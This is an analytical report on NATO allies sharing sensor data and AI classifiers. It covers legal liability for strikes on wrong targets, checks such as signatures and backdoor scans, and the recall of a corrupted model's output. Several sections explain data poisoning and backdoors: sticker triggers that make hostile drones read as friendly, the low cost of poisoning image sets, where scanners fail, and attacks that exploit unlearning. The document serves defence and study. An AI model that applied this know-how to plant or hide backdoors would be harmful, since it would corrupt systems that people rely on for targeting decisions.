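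The Belgrade bombing offers some support for the lenient view. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia recommended against holding senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information. But the committee also said commanders must have an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. An alliance that couldn't question its members' reports might not meet that standard.

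Criminal guilt is harder to prove than a breach by a state. Human Rights Watch has called for a war-crimes investigation into Minab, and Jagran's *ईरान-अमेरिका युद्ध* (2026) reports that the United Nations called the strike a war crime. Just Security doubts that the known facts would support a war-crimes conviction, because that requires the attackers to have intended to hit a civilian building. It considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge. That law covers only American service members, so it could not be used to prosecute an allied analyst who had supplied the wrong label.

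The country that supplied a false entry may also be responsible for assisting the strike. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the usual test in Article 16 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state that helps another commit an unlawful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and if the act would also be unlawful if the helping state committed it.

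An honest mistake would rarely meet this test. Country A believes the warehouse contains launchers, so it doesn't know the fact that makes the attack unlawful. Its position changes if it discovers the error and keeps supplying the entry.

Lawyers disagree about how much more the test requires. The Commission's commentary says that the helper must intend to facilitate the unlawful act, a condition the article itself doesn't state. On this narrow reading, a country that knows its classifier is unreliable might avoid responsibility because it doesn't want anyone to attack civilians. Other lawyers consider knowledge sufficient, and some would include cases where a government deliberately avoids finding out the truth. Under this broader reading, a country that ignored repeated warnings about its own data would be at greater legal risk.

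The Geneva Conventions also require states to "ensure respect" for their rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross understands this as a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent violations by partners, which could include withholding data from a careless ally. The United States rejects that interpretation.

If every country relies on the lenient readings, a strike on the wrong warehouse might leave none of them responsible. Country A made an honest mistake, the headquarters trusted A, and C fired at coordinates that the headquarters had approved. On the objective reading, C would still be responsible for destroying a civilian building, so C's representative has a strong reason to ask what A's report is based on before accepting the target.

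## Checking what a partner sends

Before country C fires at the warehouse, its representative can ask country A why it believes there are launchers inside. Partners send too many tracks, labels and model updates to question each one this way, often thousands a day, so allies also need checks that software or a test team can carry out routinely. The table compares seven of these checks.

| Check | What it examines | What a pass proves | What it misses | Main cost |
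|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Whether a file matches what the sender signed | Somebody with the sender's key signed it, and it hasn't changed since | Anything wrong before signing; a stolen key | Managing keys across many countries |
| Provenance record | The recorded history of data or a model | The recorded steps lead back to a named origin | False or missing entries | Constant record-keeping; risk to secret sources |
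| Security label (NATO 4774 and 4778) | Classification and release rules attached to data | The sender lets this partner see the data | Whether the content is accurate | Labelling all data; equipping every gateway |
| Test on national data | A model's answers to examples the receiver holds | A low failure rate on similar inputs | Untested conditions and unknown triggers | Collecting and protecting the examples |
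| Backdoor scan | A model's weights, or its reaction to artificial triggers | The scanner found no backdoor of a kind it can recognise | Weak or unfamiliar backdoors | Access to the weights; computing time; false alarms |
| Independent sensor or model | Whether two separate systems agree | A single fault in one system is an unlikely cause | Faults that both systems share | A second system; staff to resolve disagreements |
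| Source check | The evidence behind a conclusion | The conclusion follows from the evidence | Forged or ambiguous evidence | Analysts' time; access to a partner's secrets |

### Signatures prove origin, not truth

Suppose A sends B a new version of its drone classifier. A's computer first calculates a hash, a short number that would almost certainly change if anybody altered even one bit of the file. It then turns the hash into a signature using a secret key that only A holds. B's computer recalculates the hash from the file it received and uses A's public key to check it against the signature. If somebody changed the file on the way, the check fails.

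If the check succeeds, B knows that somebody with A's key signed this exact file, but not whether the classifier works. If a contractor planted a backdoor before A signed, the signed file includes it. Tracks have the same problem. When A's classifier labels a friendly drone hostile, A's system signs the wrong label and B's system verifies the signature. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the New Zealand edition of guidance that cyber agencies from eight countries issued in March 2026, contains the same warning about data sets. Signatures and hashes confirm that the data matches what its source published, but they can't reveal changes made before publication.

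Hashes and signatures do stop some practical attacks. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies, describes image collections that are stored as lists of web links. When the owner of a linked site lets its address expire, an attacker can buy the address and replace the pictures. The agencies estimate that controlling enough pictures to poison a collection often costs about $1,000, and in some cases only $60. If the curators stored a hash of every picture when they made the list, a developer who downloads the pictures later can detect the replacements and discard them. An alliance has a similar weak point wherever data passes through a relay or another country's cloud.

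Computers can sign data quickly, but managing the keys is harder. Anyone who steals A's key can sign anything as A, so the allies need a quick way to cancel it. The NSA also advises owners to use signatures that future quantum computers could not forge, and to have whoever changes a data set sign the new version.

Models that change frequently need more checking. In the AUKUS trials, the partners retrained models during flight, and a signature on the version that B tested on the ground doesn't cover the retrained version. NCSC-NZ recommends keeping a register of approved model versions and testing each new version before anyone uses it.

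### Records of where data came from

NSA recommends keeping training data in a signed database where people can add entries but not change or delete them. When somebody crops an image, the database keeps the original and stores the new version with a description of the change. Software checks the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the engineers should stop the training and search for alterations. B could use such a record to see which contractor labelled A's drone images and when.

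The record would show who supplied a label, but not whether the label was right. The agencies make a similar point about content credentials, which are signed details attached to a photograph or video that describe its maker and any edits. They help people judge whether the item is authentic, but don't establish that it is "true".

For models, NCSC-NZ recommends an AI bill of materials, which lists a model's components and training-data sources. A stricter option is a reproducible build. The developers release the components and instructions, and the receiver assembles the model and compares its checksum with the original's. If the two match, B would know that nobody had added anything outside the listed components, though one of those could contain poisoned data. But A would have to hand over its training data, which allies often can't do. Two training runs on the same data also tend to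 differ slightly, and then the checksums don't match.

In intelligence work, a full record of a claim's sources could expose an agent or an intercepted phone. As a compromise, A could give each source a meaningless number, and every partner could pass that number on with the claim. B could then see that four reports about launchers all come from source 117 and count them once. B still wouldn't know that source 117 was a clerk repeating a rumour. B also couldn't tell when the same person was talking to two intelligence services, because each would give him its own number.

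### NATO's security labels

NATO already has standards for attaching information to data. Standard 4774 defines a common format for confidentiality labels, which give an item's classification and the partners who may receive it. Standard 4778 defines how to bind these labels to the data, if necessary with a signature that exposes tampering with either. A gateway between A's and B's networks can read the label and block anything that A hasn't released to B.

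A false report about launchers can have a correct label. A high classification may make it more convincing, as the standard format probably did for the false claim about the Chinese ship.

Allies could also use the binding method, which isn't limited to classifications, to attach the classifier's version, the type of sensor and the time of observation to each track. This would help a receiver who currently sees only that "a radar" reported a drone, if the allies first agree on what the entries mean.

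### What 300 tests can establish

B can test A's classifier by giving it examples and counting the mistakes. The examples should come from B's own collection, because A may have trained the classifier on any that it supplied. Suppose B picks 300 drone images at random and the classifier labels all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, B sets that chance to 5 per cent:

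(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

B can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the classifier fails on no more than about 1 per cent of such images. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a perfect result would have been less than about 5 per cent. A single mistake in the 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

Even a failure rate of 1 per cent would produce 15 wrong labels a day if the system labelled 1,500 targets daily. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 0.1 per cent, B would need about 3,000 tests without a mistake.

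The calculation also applies only to inputs like those tested. If ten of the 300 images show snow, B has ten successful tests in snow, and the same formula gives a limit of 26 per cent for snow. The test gives no information about a trigger that appears in none of the images, such as the attacker's sticker. Near-copies add little information, so 300 frames from one video of one drone are closer to a single test than to 300.

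B may have too few examples of rare objects to check them reliably. If it has 40 recordings of a particular submarine, a test with no errors on all 40 is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 7 per cent.

Allies can test systems in a wider range of conditions by using each other's facilities. In *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, Stanley-Lockman (2021) describes American agreements with 11 countries that let the partners use each other's test sites for a fee. She points out that current methods validate deep-learning systems only for the context in which they are tested, so good results in an unfamiliar environment are valuable. In 2021 the 11 countries included Finland, Germany and the Netherlands, but not Poland, Romania or the Baltic states, where much of the eastern-flank network would operate.

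An attacker may also corrupt the test data. NCSC-NZ warns that a comparison is invalid if the reference data is poisoned too. B therefore has to protect its test images as carefully as its training images, and it shouldn't use A's classifier to label them.

### Scanning a model for backdoors

The US intelligence research agency IARPA spent several years looking for ways to detect the backdoors that ordinary tests miss. It calls backdoors "trojans" and named the programme Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI). IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their uniforms, which an attacker might train to call anyone with a military patch a civilian.

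The programme began in 2020, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports its results. Test teams prepared hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. Four groups of researchers then submitted software to estimate how likely each model was to contain a backdoor.

The groups mainly developed two methods. One, weight analysis, checks a model's weights for unusual statistical patterns without running the model. It is fast, and works best on small models when there are known clean and backdoored models to compare against. In a large model, the traces of a backdoor can be too faint to detect.

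Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that reliably makes the model give one particular answer. If a single sticker-sized pattern makes the model label almost every drone "friendly", that pattern may be a trigger. The search takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method, especially as the models grew.

The best scanners did very well on the kind of backdoor they were built to find. The testers scored them by how often they rated a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.0. In a 2024 round on language models, where the backdoors worked more than 95 per cent of the time, the best entries from four teams scored 1.0. When the testers tried the same scanners on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the lowest was roughly 0.5.

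A weak backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who can show the trigger many times. Weaker backdoors aren't always much harder to detect, however. When the testers ran a similar comparison on models that answer questions about a text, most scanners did almost as well on the weaker backdoors, and the median score fell by less than 0.05. Twelve models are also too few for a precise estimate, but a perfect score clearly depends on which backdoors the testers chose.

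Scanners also tended to fit the conditions of one round too closely. Many worked well on a different model design but were very sensitive to changes in training settings and the type of trigger. Methods built for images often needed a lot of work before they could handle text. TrojAI did not cover audio models, language models with more than about seven billion parameters, or AI agents. Its results therefore provide little evidence about the AUKUS submarine-sound algorithms or the chains of agents in the earlier experiments.

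The final report's summary calls traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models. The models in the round with four perfect scores had fixed phrases as triggers, but newer attacks can use a topic or the course of a conversation as the trigger, which gives a scanner far more possibilities to search.

### What an alarm means

A scanner can raise an alarm even when nobody has attacked the model. The researchers found that clean models also learn false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that these can look like planted triggers. The difference may matter little for B's safety, because an enemy could exploit either. It matters more for relations with A, whose engineers or supplier might be wrongly accused of sabotage.

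If planted backdoors are rare, most alarms will be false even with a fairly good scanner. Suppose two of 100 exchanged models have a backdoor. A scanner that catches 90 per cent of backdoors and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean models will find about two backdoors and raise about ten false alarms. These rates are invented, but they show why B would need a second way to investigate a flagged model.

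Seeing the suspected trigger would help the engineers. One TrojAI team used image-generating software to make reconstructed triggers easier to recognise. It entered its method in a competition where 100 people chose what each reconstruction showed from eight options. Ninety-two per cent recognised a clownfish and 82 per cent a smiley face, both small patches on the original images. Only 5 per cent recognised an elephant-skin texture applied to the whole picture. Engineers might therefore identify a symbol painted on a drone but miss a trigger that is an overall texture.

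Even if B finds a backdoor, it may not be able to remove it. Reese and colleagues describe it as an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance. Retraining and similar methods can weaken a backdoor, but B couldn't be sure they had removed it completely.

B can't scan a model if A or its supplier keeps the weights secret. SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'* quotes Reese, TrojAI's manager, as saying that the researchers developing weight analysis assumed they had access to the weights. He would like an organisation to test AI models before governments buy them, much as Underwriters Laboratories certifies electrical products. An allied laboratory could examine a model without giving its weights to every member. But the members would have to trust the laboratory, and one successful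 attack on it could expose all the models it held.

### Comparing results and going back to the evidence

B can also compare A's output with the output of a system that doesn't depend on A. For example, B can check a reported position with a second radar, or run a separately trained classifier on the same image. B doesn't have to guess the trigger in advance, because it only needs to notice that the outputs differ.

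NSA recommends combining several distinct models, because poisoned data may affect only some of them. NCSC-NZ also recommends this, but notes that it takes more resources and may be impractical where the risk is low. The robust aggregation rules for joint training work on a similar principle.

For an intelligence report, the equivalent is a source check. In Wang and Mannby's experiment, source checks worked well except against convincing forgeries. A check takes an analyst's time and may require A to reveal a secret, so allies might insist on one only for claims that could lead to a strike. Minor errors would then stay in the archives.

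### What the allied agencies recommend

The May 2025 guidance, from agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends signatures, provenance records, encryption, access controls and regular risk assessments. It also suggests that buyers consider asking data and model providers to certify formally that their products contain no known compromised data. A supplier could sign such a certificate in good faith without knowing that its product contains a backdoor.

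Two other recommendations need caution. NSA suggests adding clean training data to outnumber the poisoned examples if there are only a few, but extra clean text gave no such protection in a later experiment by Souly and colleagues. NSA also suggests that gradual changes in a model's performance are more likely to be natural and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but it would miss a dormant backdoor or an attacker who makes many small shifts.

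Australia first published the other guidance on its own in October 2025. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations* lists Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States as having joined the March 2026 revision. According to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026), the main additions included quarantining and testing data. Under this advice, an organisation should keep outside data on isolated computers and move it to internal systems only after it passes basic security tests.

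The agencies also warn that a model file can contain ordinary malicious software, which may run as soon as someone loads the model. File formats that store only the weights prevent much of this, usually with few disadvantages. Commercial scanners may also help, but NCSC-NZ concedes that their effectiveness can be hard to verify.

This guidance also claims that earlier joint reporting confirmed that attackers are already poisoning training data. It cites the May 2025 document, which explains how such attacks work and what they might cost but doesn't identify a victim. The claim may be true, but outsiders can't verify it from either document.

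Neither guidance document addresses exchanges between allied armed forces. The May 2025 document is partly for defence contractors and owners of national-security systems, so a defence ministry can apply it to its own systems. The March 2026 document is for organisations that develop AI or buy it from vendors, and suggests contracts with audit rights and duties to report incidents. B can demand these terms from a company, but it can hardly demand to inspect A's intelligence archive. Of the countries behind the two documents, only Britain, Canada and the United States belong to NATO.

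### Two national models that disagree

In May 2026, Major General Paul Lynch, a British officer who directs NATO's intelligence policy, described a problem that none of these checks would settle. In his hypothetical example, two members each train a model on their own satellite images, with their own labelling conventions, and their reports to a NATO commander contradict each other. Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* quotes him asking which report the commander should use, "on what basis, with what confidence?"

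Suppose A's model labels an object a launcher with 90 per cent confidence, and B's labels it a truck with 80 per cent confidence. A model's confidence can be wrong, so the commander should check it against the model's accuracy in earlier tests. If A's model was right only 60 per cent of the time when its confidence was 90 per cent, while B's was right 80 per cent of the time when its confidence was 80 per cent, the commander should favour B's report despite its lower confidence. The reports may not contradict each other if A calls any vehicle with a launch rail a "launcher" and B uses the word only for loaded ones.

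Lynch wants agreed standards for how nations train and document their models, how they attribute AI products, and how much confidence each use requires. He said NATO has decades of experience with common air defence standards and will decide within three years whether to apply the same rigour to AI. At present, even commercial satellite data reaches NATO's intelligence systems mostly through exceptions and workarounds.

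Members also have to use a standard, and NATO has no mechanism to enforce AI standards, according to *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. NATO's 2021 strategy lists six principles, including reliability and traceability, but the alliance would have to work out detailed guidance for each. Members can't rely on one general accuracy test, because no "master" data set exists that could measure AI performance across all tasks. They would need separate tests for drones, vehicles and submarine sounds.

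NATO also had a research team study threats to coalition AI systems for a year, as Trifiletti reports in *NATO Leverages MITRE’s AI Expertise*. Two specialists from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, led the team. Its aims included sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities and developing exercises in which friendly experts attack a system. The article describes the team at its start, so it contains no findings.

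It does mention American aviation as a model for sharing information about faults. Airlines and the government pool safety data, and MITRE anonymises it before passing it on. Allies might report a corrupted classifier more readily if partners learned about the fault but not whose system it was. But anonymity wouldn't be enough when partners need to know which classifier to stop using.

### One common model or several national ones

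The alliance could avoid contradictions like Lynch's by giving every member the same model. If A and B then got different results, they would know the images or the settings were the cause. One laboratory could also test and scan the model thoroughly for all the members. But the members would no longer be independent checks on each other, just as when they share a supplier.

Suppose the allies classify 1,500 objects a day as either military or civilian, and any one model is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If they share a model, it mislabels 75 objects a day, and there is no disagreement to reveal the errors. If they use two separate national models whose errors are independent, both are wrong about the same object only about four times a day (0.05 × 0.05 × 1,500), so far fewer errors go undetected. But the models disagree about roughly 143 objects a day, and analysts have to find out which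 model is right each time. In practice the models' errors would overlap more than this, so the reduction in undetected errors would be smaller.

TrojAI offers some indirect evidence that using different scanners helps. Combining scanners from several teams worked better than combining scanners from a single team, although the benefit of combining scanners varied on models held back from the main test. Several countries that each scan a shared model with their own software may therefore find more problems than a single laboratory would.

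National models can have the common documentation, metadata and interfaces that Lynch asked for, so the need for standards doesn't require a common model. The alliance could also maintain a shared set of test images, so that a commander can see how often each model is right when its stated confidence is 90 per cent. Each country should keep a second set private, in case somebody corrupts the shared one or trains a model to pass it.

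The best arrangement is probably for allies to share common standards but use at least two separately trained models for labels that can lead to a strike. The countries building these models would also have to obtain their training labels separately to avoid shared errors. A common model may be good enough for routine sorting.

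## Disconnecting a corrupted source and recalling what it sent

Even good checks sometimes find a fault only after partners have used the results. Suppose country A installs an update to its drone classifier, and the new version labels any drone carrying a certain sticker as "friendly". The classifier sends the allies 200 identifications a day, and six days pass before an analyst in country B becomes suspicious. The allies then have to keep new errors out and find the ones they already hold. Finding the old errors usually takes longer, because the partners have copied them into their own tracks, reports and training data.

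The table lists the steps in order. Armies publish little about disconnecting an ally, so who would decide is mostly inferred from who owns each system.

| Step | Who would probably decide | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | Any crew or analyst; only A can examine the model | Public accounts of EFDI give no threshold for acting |
| Notice to partners | The force or agency that produced the output | The US has rules for intelligence reports |
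| Quarantine of new data | Each receiving country, for its own network | Countries control their own data; nobody has said who could block a member for everyone |
| Tracing of earlier data | Each country that used the data | US agencies must be able to trace their own reports |
| Correction | Whoever issued the product | The CIA's director has ordered retractions |
| Rollback or retraining | The model's owner or supplier; for a joint model, whoever runs the aggregator | Depends on contracts and agreements that are mostly secret |
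| Reconnection | Each receiving country | Public accounts of EFDI describe no test or time limit |

### When suspicion is strong enough

A's classifier gets about one image in 20 wrong even when it works properly, so a few bad labels don't prove that it is corrupted. The analyst needs to find a pattern in the errors. Suppose two hostile drones carried the sticker and the classifier called both friendly. If its errors were independent, it would get both wrong by chance once in 400 cases (0.05 × 0.05). But drones also differ in colour, shape, height and many other ways, and an analyst who compares 1,000 features, each found on two drones, should expect two or three such coincidences.

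With four drones and four errors, the chance for any one feature falls to 1 in 160,000. Even among 1,000 features, the chance of a coincidence is then only about 1 in 160. But waiting for that much evidence means letting four hostile drones through. B could take a mild step after two errors, such as marking A's labels as doubtful, and block the labels after four. B also has to ask A, which has the logs, the training images and the earlier versions of the model.

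### Warning the partners

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, set out detailed public rules for withdrawing false information in a policy memorandum. *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products* defines a "substantive recall" as the withdrawal of a product because of serious concerns about its accuracy, source or reasoning. An agency recalling a product must notify everyone who received the original, explain the reason for the recall and what recipients should do, and name a contact.

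Every agency must also be able to find its own products that repeat or rely on the withdrawn one, and must warn their readers. A central database is meant to list all revised and recalled products. Each agency appoints a person or office to make sure notices go out and someone acts on them.

These rules are sensible, but they bind only American agencies and don't mention foreign partners. They also require a separate notice for each product. That works for a few reports, but recalling the output of A's classifier would take 1,200 notices. One notice covering a model version and a range of dates would be more practical, if the allies had agreed on its format beforehand.

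The first version of the rules dates from August 2005, the same year the presidential WMD Commission described what had happened without them. Colin Powell's speech drew on Curveball and on another man already known to be a fabricator, whose information had also been used in the October 2002 estimate. The commission's *Case Study* concludes that a uniform duty to recall or reissue such reports could have prevented this. The commission also found that the President's Daily Brief had used information from a known fabricator months after an official notice about him.

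A written warning about a source therefore doesn't stop people from using his reports. An analyst who opens an old report may never have seen the warning. ODNI now wants agencies to link these notices electronically to the original report whenever possible, so that an analyst who opens it would see the warning there.

The authority to withdraw reports can lie with the head of an agency. Lyngaas, in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*, describes a recent case in which the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered 19 products retracted or substantively revised. The CIA said a review had found that they fell short on analytic standards and political independence. One dated from the Obama administration, so it was at least nine years old. The case did not concern corrupted data, so a partner that receives a recall notice can't assume that the facts in the report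 were wrong. It needs to know the reason for the recall before it decides what to do with its own reports.

### Keeping new data out

B rarely needs to block everything A sends. If only the classifier is faulty, B can ignore its labels and keep using the positions from A's radars.

B can also keep using a suspect sensor but give its data less weight. In the earlier fusion example, stating a variance of 10,000 instead of 1 cut the error from 495 metres to 5 metres. B's software could replace A's stated variance with the larger one until A has found the fault. If A's sensor turns out to be sound, B will have lost some accuracy for a few hours.

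Sometimes partners need a firmer separation, and engineers can build it into a network in several ways.

*National partitions.* Under the EFDI plan, each country keeps its data in its own cloud. B can extend this by storing what it imports from A separately from its own data, so that it can hide all of A's entries with one command. Fused tracks are harder to separate, because they already combine both countries' reports. If B has kept A's original report, it can reverse the inverse-variance calculation:

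1/v = 1/v_fused − 1/v_A

x = v × (x_fused/v_fused − x_A/v_A)

Suppose A reported a drone at 24 metres and B's own radar put it at 0, both with a variance of 100. The fused position is 12 metres, with a variance of 50. Removing A's report gives a variance v, where 1/v = 1/50 − 1/100, so v = 100, and a position x = 100 × (12/50 − 24/100) = 0, which are the values from B's own radar.

This works for a single fusion of independent reports. But over several minutes, the software may also have used the wrong track to decide which later echoes belonged to the drone, and may have rejected some of B's correct ones. Subtracting A's reports doesn't restore those echoes. B would have to rerun the whole period without A's data, which is possible only if it stored the measurements.

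A controlled gateway between two networks can read security labels, and it can also block one model's output or hold it for a check. Holding works for reports but less well for tracks. If a gateway delays each update by ten seconds, a drone flying at 50 metres per second will have moved 500 metres by the time B sees its position. A gateway also checks only the data that passes through it. If country C merges A's labels into its national picture, those labels can still reach B under C's name.

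*Limits on what one source can trigger.* The network could let one country's identification put a symbol on the display and point a camera at the object, but require a second, independent source before anyone fires. This limit becomes more useful as planning becomes automatic. According to UA.News, Norrie said that AI could help generate thousands of options for engaging targets, so one wrong label could set off a lot of work before anyone questions it.

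But the rule conflicts with a main purpose of EFDI, which is to let one country fire at what another has detected. If 30 of 100 attacking drones are visible only to A's sensors, the allies can't engage those 30 until another source detects them. An exception for urgent threats would help, though an attacker could then try to make a false threat look urgent. A daily limit on identifications from each source would stop a broken classifier that suddenly sends 2,000 instead of 200, but it could also block real identifications during an attack, when the number would also surge.

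According to DeCamp, Norrie says that the network's common data layer "allows nodes to operate in isolation". A node is any connected unit, such as a radar site or a command post. A node that can run on its own sensors and computers can leave the network without shutting down, so disconnecting it is a realistic option.

However, officials describe this feature mainly as protection against damage and jamming. The network is supposed to be "self-healing", which *‘Every sensor and shooter’ as NATO’s eastern flank prepares ‘one kill web’* in LondonLovesBusiness describes as automatically rerouting information when something breaks. Antena 3 reports that when one node fails, the others immediately take over its functions. The Atlantic Council recommends cloud storage partly because it keeps critical intelligence available even if individual nodes are compromised.

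Those features protect false data as well as true data. If A's false report is stored in five places, deleting one copy leaves four. If B cuts its link to A, a self-healing network might treat the cut as damage and deliver the same labels by another route. To prevent this, the block has to apply to the source's identity instead of the connection. Norrie's "identity-based" design might make that possible, but he hasn't described such a function.

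An isolated node also keeps whatever it had before it was disconnected, including any corrupted model. It then receives less information, which may have contributed to the Patriot crew mistakenly shooting down the British Tornado.

| Design | Cost in coverage | Cost in speed | Cost in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| National partitions | Hiding A's partition removes everything only A could see | Searching and fusing across partitions takes longer | Members may suspect each other of holding back their best data |
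| Gateways | A broad filter stops true data along with false | Every held item arrives late | The filtered country may take it as an accusation |
| Limits on one source | No response to objects that only one country can see | Crews wait for a second source | Small, if the same limit applies to everyone |
| Standalone nodes | Each node sees only what its own sensors detect | Quick local decisions, slow joint ones | Units may get used to planning without their partners |

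### Tracing six days of identifications

In six days, A's classifier has sent 1,200 identifications. Suppose the partners used 300 of them, each in two products, such as a target file and an intelligence report. If no product includes more than one identification, 600 products need review.

At half an hour each, this takes 300 hours. The 50 reviewers in the earlier targeting example work 600 hours a day between them, so they could finish in half a day. This estimate holds only if provenance records link each product to the model version used to produce it.

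Without such records, every product from those six days is suspect. If the allies issue 1,500 a day, they would have 9,000 products to review, which would take 4,500 hours. The same reviewers would need seven and a half days, during which nobody would check new targets. If the records name only the country, the amount of work falls in between, because the reviewers would have to examine everything that used data from A.

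Most of the 600 products will be correct. If the fault affected 2 per cent of the identifications, 24 were wrong. The partners probably used about six of those, which led to 12 wrong products. Withdrawing all 600 would remove 588 correct ones, perhaps including warnings about real threats. It makes more sense to mark all 600 as under review immediately and withdraw products individually, starting with those that could lead to a strike.

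The recall can grow if later products draw on the affected ones. Suppose every two affected products lead, on average, to one more. The original 600 lead to 300 more, those lead to 150, and the total approaches 1,200. If each product led to at least one new one on average, the total would keep growing until somebody stopped it.

The number of identifications the allies have to trace also depends on when the fault began. A knows when it installed the update, but it has to show that the update introduced the fault. If the backdoor was already in a version installed six weeks earlier, the allies have to trace 48 days of output, or 9,600 identifications instead of 1,200.

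### Correcting the copies

When A deletes a false identification from its own system, B's reports don't change. An analyst may have written "friendly drones regularly cross this area" without mentioning A or its classifier. A search for A's entry number won't find that sentence, and no software is guaranteed to find every paraphrase. The misled AI agents in the earlier experiments likewise kept repeating a claim after its source was gone.

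The form of a correction matters with AI search tools because the language model reads only a few passages. If B files the recall notice as a separate document, the model may read the false report and miss the notice. ODNI's rules might happen to help, since they require a notice to repeat as much of the original's title as possible, so a search that finds the report would probably find the notice too. It would be safer to remove the report from the search index and keep a marked copy for investigators.

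If a crew is preparing to act on a false label, a written correction is too slow, so an officer has to call them. Anyone who receives a correction also needs to know what to believe instead, because "this drone is not friendly" and "we no longer know whether this drone is friendly" require different responses.

### Rollback, retraining and unlearning

A can reinstall the previous version of its classifier within minutes if it kept a copy. This rollback removes the fault only if the update introduced it, so it would not remove a backdoor that was already in the model A originally downloaded. A also loses any improvements from the update, such as the ability to recognise a new type of drone.

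A jointly trained model is harder to restore. Suppose A sends its first corrupted update in round 12 of 40. The aggregator can't simply subtract A's contributions, because from round 13 on, the other countries were training a model that A's corrupted update had influenced. Going back to the end of round 11 removes the corruption but also discards 29 rounds of everyone's work.

Major General Lynch, the NATO intelligence official who asked for common AI standards, also said NATO needs one common AI model and interface, according to Military Times' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026). If all members used the same model, they would all have to roll it back at once, and none would have a separate model to use in the meantime.

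Retraining from scratch is the usual remedy for bad training data, but A's engineers must find that data first. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any poisoned data they miss goes into the new model and can bring the backdoor back. It is uncertain how much they can miss before that happens. In the language-model experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, but 100 were not. Engineers who found 150 of the 250 might therefore have stopped that attack, since only 100 would have remained. If the attacker had planted 500 and the engineers had found half, the remaining 250 would probably still have been enough.

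Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular examples from a finished model without fully retraining it. *Delta-Influence* (2024) explains that the result should ideally match a model retrained without those examples. Researchers developed the idea for privacy law, under which a person can ask a company to delete their data. The company then knows exactly which data to remove, whereas engineers responding to an attack often know only some of the poisoned examples.

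Schoepf and Foster designed their method for this situation. It builds on an earlier one called SSD, which reduces the weights that matter much more for the unwanted examples than for the rest. Their version handles unusual values better. It also reduced the model's ordinary accuracy less, by an average of 1.41 per cent, compared with 5.68 per cent for SSD.

Other results are less encouraging. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning methods on image classifiers under the favourable assumption that the owner had already identified the poisoned data. Success against backdoors and wrong labels varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack. When the number of mislabelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000, the PGU method could no longer preserve the model's accuracy.

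Attackers can also exploit unlearning. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that planted data can make some fast unlearning methods much slower, which removes their main advantage over retraining. The survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists attacks in which a deletion request makes the model forget too much or activates a backdoor. In one version, the attacker supplies poisoned examples along with others that cancel their effect, then asks the model's owner to delete the canceling examples. A compromised member of a joint training project could do this by withdrawing part of its own data.

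Unlearning is therefore useful for keeping a model in limited service while engineers prepare a replacement. It isn't reliable enough yet for labels that can lead to a strike, because A couldn't show B that the backdoor was gone. It also repairs only the model A applies it to, so if B trained its own classifier on A's labels, B has to find those labels and repair that classifier separately.

### Letting the source back in

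Once A has replaced its classifier, B can test the new one on 100 images of hostile drones with the sticker. A repaired classifier should get about 95 right, and one with a working backdoor almost none. The test takes about an hour, but it checks only for the trigger the allies have discovered.

B can learn more from a trial period in which it receives A's labels and compares them with its own, but doesn't show them to its crews. If the two countries both see 50 drones a day, B can make 300 comparisons in six days. A classifier that is 95 per cent accurate should make about 15 mistakes, and B can check whether those mistakes have anything in common. During the trial, the alliance goes another six days without using A's labels.

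It is easy to overlook the danger from units that were disconnected during the crisis. A command post that worked alone for those six days has received no recall notices, so its computers still hold the false entries. When it reconnects, its software may send those entries to everyone else because the other units lack them. The command post should therefore download and apply the list of recalled items before it sends anything.

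### Why a member may say nothing

The response depends on A telling its partners, and A has reasons not to. A useful warning would explain which drones the classifier misses, and an enemy who learned this could exploit it. Telling 31 allies also raises the chance that the attacker learns the corruption has been discovered and hides other traces. A may also fear embarrassment or losing access to its partners' intelligence.

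An alliance should keep the consequences of reporting a fault small, including any loss of access, because a punishment that is too strict can encourage silence. Suppose a member that reports a fault loses access for one month, and a member caught hiding one loses it for a year. If A thinks its partners have a 20 per cent chance of discovering the fault, it would lose 2.4 months on average by staying silent, so it should report. If reporting instead led to a three-month suspension, silence would be the better choice. Governments don't decide by such sums alone, and A also has soldiers who depend on the shared picture.

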